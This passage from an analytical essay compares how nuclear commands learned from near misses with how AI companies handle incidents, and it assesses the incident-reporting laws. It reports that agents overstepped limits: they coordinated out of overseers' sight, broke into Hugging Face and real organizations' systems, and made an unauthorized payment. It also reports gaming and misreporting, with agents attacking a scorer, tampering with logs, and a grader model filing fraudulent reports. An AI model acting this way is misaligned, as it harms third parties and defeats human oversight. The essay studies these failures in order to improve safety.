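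Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are not yet able to learn in this way. When fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. They say that when an AI system misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behavior is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. This contrast is slightly overstated, because NORAD's officers had a way to catch the next false warning even though NORAD could not reproduce its failure of November 1979. A safeguard can work against a fault that nobody understands, but people then depend entirely on the safeguard.

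Other writers also think small failures will persuade the public. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI risk assumed apparent safety would quickly give way to catastrophe, which looks less likely now that AI abilities have proved so uneven. In the LessWrong discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, one commenter expects AI employees to embezzle money and AI assistants to threaten and manipulate their users, and thinks such events will convince most people that there is a serious problem. Sydney did threaten its users, but hardly anyone changed their mind about AI as a result. Embezzlement might persuade more people because it would cause financial losses.

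Disasters have sometimes led quickly to new rules. Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, governments had negotiated two binding conventions on nuclear accidents. But they already had the International Atomic Energy Agency to draft them, and it had the experts and counted the Soviet Union as a member. The Fukushima meltdown of 2011, which had the same official severity rating, produced only a non-binding action plan. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that COVID did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though many experts thought a laboratory leak might have caused the pandemic.

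Three Mile Island is a better test of Sagan's finding, because it was much closer to a near miss. The reactor partly melted in March 1979, but it released very little radiation and nobody died immediately. Some 140,000 people fled anyway. Regulators reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. Hardly anyone concluded that the system had worked, although Brown drew roughly that conclusion about NORAD's false warning the same year. The reactor accident was public and wrecked an expensive plant, while the false warning was over in minutes and left no damage. People may therefore learn more from AI incidents that leave visible damage than from ones a company catches in time, even when the second kind is more dangerous.

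### False assurance from prior success

Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" describes how an organization comes to accept a departure from its safety standards because no disaster has followed. Before Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings that sealed its booster rockets. Each shuttle that returned safely made the erosion look more acceptable. Gwern also uses the term to explain why investigators find so many ignored warnings after a disaster. The pattern closely resembles Sagan's finding, except that the nuclear commands usually repaired the fault and took comfort in the rest of the system, while NASA kept flying with the fault.

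Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies, and call the part closest to Sagan "false assurance from prior success." A company tests a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and treats a good score as evidence of safety. If it then releases the model and nothing goes wrong, people take this as confirmation of both the model and the tests. The longer record of success makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model, even though that model is more capable. Barkett and colleagues call the inference from no disaster to safety logically invalid, which is a slight overstatement, as the worked example showed.

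Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also object to treating benchmark scores as a measure of safety, but for a different reason. They think safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who use a model and the incentives of those who release it, and a benchmark tests only one component. They draw on Vaughan, Perrow and the high reliability theorist Karl Weick, and want organizations to treat near misses as information about the state of the system. They also reject the usual debate about existential risk from AI, which they think distracts from how accidents happen in real systems. So one can accept the argument about near misses without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

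Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their analogy. They chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX because investigators had documented those failures thoroughly, but the cases cannot show how often the same habits end in disaster. They say they have no conclusive evidence of drift at AI companies. A company that revises its safety policy may be drifting or learning, and the evidence so far fits both. Engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is an anomaly. They also concede that people in AI talk about these risks far more than people at NASA or Boeing did before their disasters.

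A further difficulty for Barkett and colleagues' theory is that deviance requires a standard, and AI companies have no mature standard to depart from. They think this makes the danger worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. It also makes the theory harder to test, since nobody can measure how far a company has drifted without a standard to compare it with.

### From nuclear commands to AI companies

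Some of the conditions Sagan described probably exist at AI companies. Commercial secrecy can keep one company from learning about another's near misses, much as classification kept accident reports from warhead designers. Companies set, run and enforce most of their own safety tests, so the people who judge an incident often have a stake in the answer. They are also under pressure to release models before their competitors do, as the military commands were to keep their forces ready at all times. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that NASA had no competitor to beat when it launched Challenger despite evidence of a possibly fatal flaw.

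In other respects, AI companies have better chances to learn. A Cold War command might see a serious false warning once in several years, while millions of people use a popular AI model every day and constantly run into its failures. Outside researchers can test a released model, whereas nobody outside the government could test NORAD's computers. Courts can force a company to hand over documents, and customers can leave. Technology companies have also learned to keep their services running, which Kroll and colleagues credit partly to studying every serious outage.

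Each of these advantages has a limit. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns of alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to safety concerns because potential failures are so frequent. Outsiders usually cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. Courts and customers mostly react to harm that has already happened, so a near miss may never reach them. An outage loses the company money immediately, whereas a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

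People also agree less about what counts as a near miss in AI than they did at NORAD, where everyone knew which disaster they were trying to prevent and could tell that a false attack warning was a step toward it. People who disagree about the danger from AI will also disagree about whether a given event came close to it. A good test record is harder to interpret as well, because a model, unlike a radar, might behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

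Finally, AI companies replace their models far more often than the Air Force replaced its bombers or radars. Boeing's experience shows the danger of applying a safety record to a changed system. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a flight-control system planned for the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and it caused two fatal crashes. A new AI model usually shares much of its design and training with the last one, so the earlier record is some evidence of its safety. But that evidence is weakest for the model's new abilities, which are the most likely to make an old safeguard inadequate. Barkett and colleagues therefore want companies to treat past releases as "precedent rather than proof" and produce fresh evidence of safety for each more capable generation.

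## Have AI companies learned from their near misses, and would incident reporting help?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see their full abilities. The tests ran in environments that were supposed to have no internet access. The break-in did real harm, so it was more than a near miss, but agents with that much access could have done far more. Several earlier, smaller failures were near misses in the ordinary sense.

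### The break-in

Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages through a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

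Many of these agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed came from that group. The agents still worked out how to produce the answers within hours. But they had read that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

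According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

No safeguard at OpenAI is known to have stopped the attack. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, while investigating an alert about agents that had taken control of one of its research clusters. Harold Brown said after the false warning of November 1979 that the systems had worked as designed, but nobody could say that about this attack.

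### The warnings OpenAI missed

The weeks before the attack fit Sagan's finding much better. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff correctly traced it to agents in a hacking test that were passing messages through the software store, and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' access, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to pass messages and another way onto the internet.

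OpenAI's repairs were quick and apparently competent, but they dealt with the software store and left the agents' behavior alone. Something similar happened at NORAD in June 1980, when engineers changed the software to catch a repeat of an error and the error got through three days later. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage also did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered, although staff had identified it on 27 June. Sagan blamed military secrecy for much of this kind of failure to share information, but here it happened inside a single company.

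An unnoticed failure in AI training can make the model worse, whereas an unnoticed false alarm at NORAD left the warning system as it was. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, and whatever the model did to earn the reward becomes more common. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had rewarded it for probing the systems around it, and that the probing increased as training went on. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who says that a scoring program that misses cheating "pays out anyway," which makes the cheating more likely next time.

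### A warning shot, with reassurances

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and said it should never have occurred. It locked away the main model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had already been using automated monitors to read the reasoning that models write down as they work, but it had not run them on these tests. By October it said the monitors covered all its reinforcement learning and testing.

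One change directly addresses the mistake of 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Barkett and colleagues point out that before the Challenger launch, engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It will also cause needless stops, and staff may find it harder to follow after many false alarms.

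Other parts of OpenAI's account are more comforting than the facts justify. The technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events," which is close to Brown's "freak incident." Those events were impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But every model had failed the same 22 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI says its models rarely gave up.

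OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is a new version of "the system worked," because OpenAI is claiming that the system would have worked if it had been switched on. OpenAI tested the claim on records of the actual attack, which gives it some weight. But the company had already used lessons from the attack to improve its monitors, so catching the same attack again is an easier test than catching a different one. And on 27 June, people received the alert and decided to let the test continue.

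Wijk and colleagues could not check these claims. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later takeover of its research cluster. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They took no payment. They admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

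### Other incidents

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because someone had misconfigured the test machines. In the worst case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it managed to contact had noticed anything. Matthijs Maas had feared that companies would hide incidents from each other, but in this case OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find incidents it had missed for months.

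Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day the search began. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the company temporarily halted training and reorganized. But Anthropic's reading of the incidents is more hopeful than OpenAI's. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend. It says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior. It also expresses "cautious optimism," partly because the newest of the three models stopped once it recognized that its target was real.

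One case of stopping is very little evidence, as the worked example showed, and Anthropic says it would need more testing to be confident. The oldest model's behavior is harder to explain as an operational failure. In all four of its runs, it recognized that the system was real and carried on, though in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Correcting the network settings would have prevented the harm, but it would not have changed the model's behavior.

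The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the same misconfiguration affected a social network company, which blamed Irregular, the contractor that had also helped run Anthropic's tests. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The fullest public accounts are still the ones OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about themselves.

OpenAI's openness also had limits. In September outside researchers showed that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki, starting in mid-May. The company had known for weeks and said it had kept quiet because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared," according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That is a poor reason, since a repeated failure is more worrying than a single one. After the story broke, OpenAI said it was past time to set standards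 for disclosure. On 16 September it published six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini describes one in which an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In the latest case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

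The number of incidents is hard to interpret, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more than one that doesn't. The delays in discovering them are easier to judge. In October, OpenAI published four incidents from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. Until then it could not learn from those three or warn anyone they affected.

### Learning or drift?

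Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial way to tell whether a company that revises its safety policy is learning or drifting. Revisions that reflect learning should follow new safety information, while those that reflect drift should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release. They also expect drift to make the wording more permissive, and learning to add conditions to the company's safety thresholds or strengthen them.

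By this test, most of what OpenAI and Anthropic changed after July looks like learning. The changes came soon after the incidents and made the rules stricter, and some slowed the companies down. One change suggests the opposite. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, while preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI gave the team's duties to other groups, and it is hard to tell from outside whether this weakened the monitoring or only reorganized it.

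The test has two weaknesses here. Anthropic's search followed a competitor's announcement, but the announcement was also safety information, so the two explanations overlap. The test also leaves out publicity. OpenAI had safety information in late May and again on 27 June, but it made its large changes only after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and it promised a disclosure policy only after the press exposed the wiki incident. A company may simply respond to embarrassment, which would improve its conduct after public failures but do little about private ones.

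Barkett and colleagues intended their test for a long series of published policies, which researchers could code and compare with a timeline of events, so five months at two companies cannot settle whether AI companies learn from near misses. The evidence so far suggests that both companies can learn quickly from a serious incident that outsiders know about. The evidence that they learn from minor incidents that only their own staff see is much weaker, and OpenAI did not do so in May and June.

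### What the law makes companies report

Legal reporting duties could make a company disclose an incident before a journalist finds it. The main ones for advanced AI are in California's SB 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

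| | Must a company report an event that hurt nobody? | To whom | How fast | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Rarely; mainly if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only in anonymized annual summaries |
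| RAISE Act | Rarely; the definition largely follows California's | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not as individual reports |
| EU code | Yes for a serious cybersecurity breach; otherwise generally only for serious harm or disruption | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of incident; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | No |

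Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws would not cover the incidents at OpenAI. The break-in at Hugging Face is debatable, because some agents tampered with the records of their own actions, which might count as deception under California's rule. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the rule excludes tests designed to provoke deception, so a company could decide that the law did not apply.

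The break-in looks more like the kind of security breach the EU code covers. The wiki incident fits neither of the code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. Probably none of the three rules would have required OpenAI to report what its staff saw in late May. These rules mostly apply once something has gone badly wrong, whereas the incidents Sagan studied were useful because they revealed a weakness before anyone was hurt.

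### Two models from aviation

Barkett and colleagues recommend copying two American institutions. One is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and warns the industry. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

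This would help with two of the obstacles Sagan described, fear of blame and secrecy between units. Someone at an AI company who thought a test should have been stopped could tell people outside the management chain, and other companies could learn about the problem without learning which company had it. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, so readers might easily guess which one a report came from, and the useful details may be trade secrets. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the existing voluntary databases usually leave out sensitive material such as a model's written reasoning, which investigators need to find the cause. People also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and OpenAI took two months or more to notice some of its June incidents. For AI, automated monitoring may have to supply many of the reports that people supply in aviation.

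The National Transportation Safety Board addresses a different obstacle, which is that leaders can choose the explanation that suits them. The board investigates accidents and some serious incidents independently of the regulator and the industry, and publishes its findings. If OpenAI's break-in had been an air crash, the investigators would have set the inquiry's dates themselves and examined the decision of 27 June as well as the agents. However, the board can only recommend changes. Over sixteen years, Sandia's engineers found that correct recommendations achieve little when someone else controls the weapons.

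Some proposals for AI come close to this model. METR wants companies to log every incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose regular outside audits, with extra reviews after serious incidents. Auditors would examine how a company makes safety decisions, including decisions about models it uses only internally. Standard terms of engagement would stop the company from seeking out a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues concede that the most demanding audits, which could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

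Independent investigators can still misread the evidence. Senators Hart and Goldwater did not work for NORAD, had access to its records and published what they found, including the missing logs and the divided responsibility. They still concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly." An AI investigator could make the same mistake with far more complete records. It would help to require every investigation to estimate how often the initiating failure happens, establish what stopped it this time, and test whether the same safeguard would stop a more capable model. Five weeks of work by OpenAI and three outside researchers did not fully establish what stopped the failure at Hugging Face.
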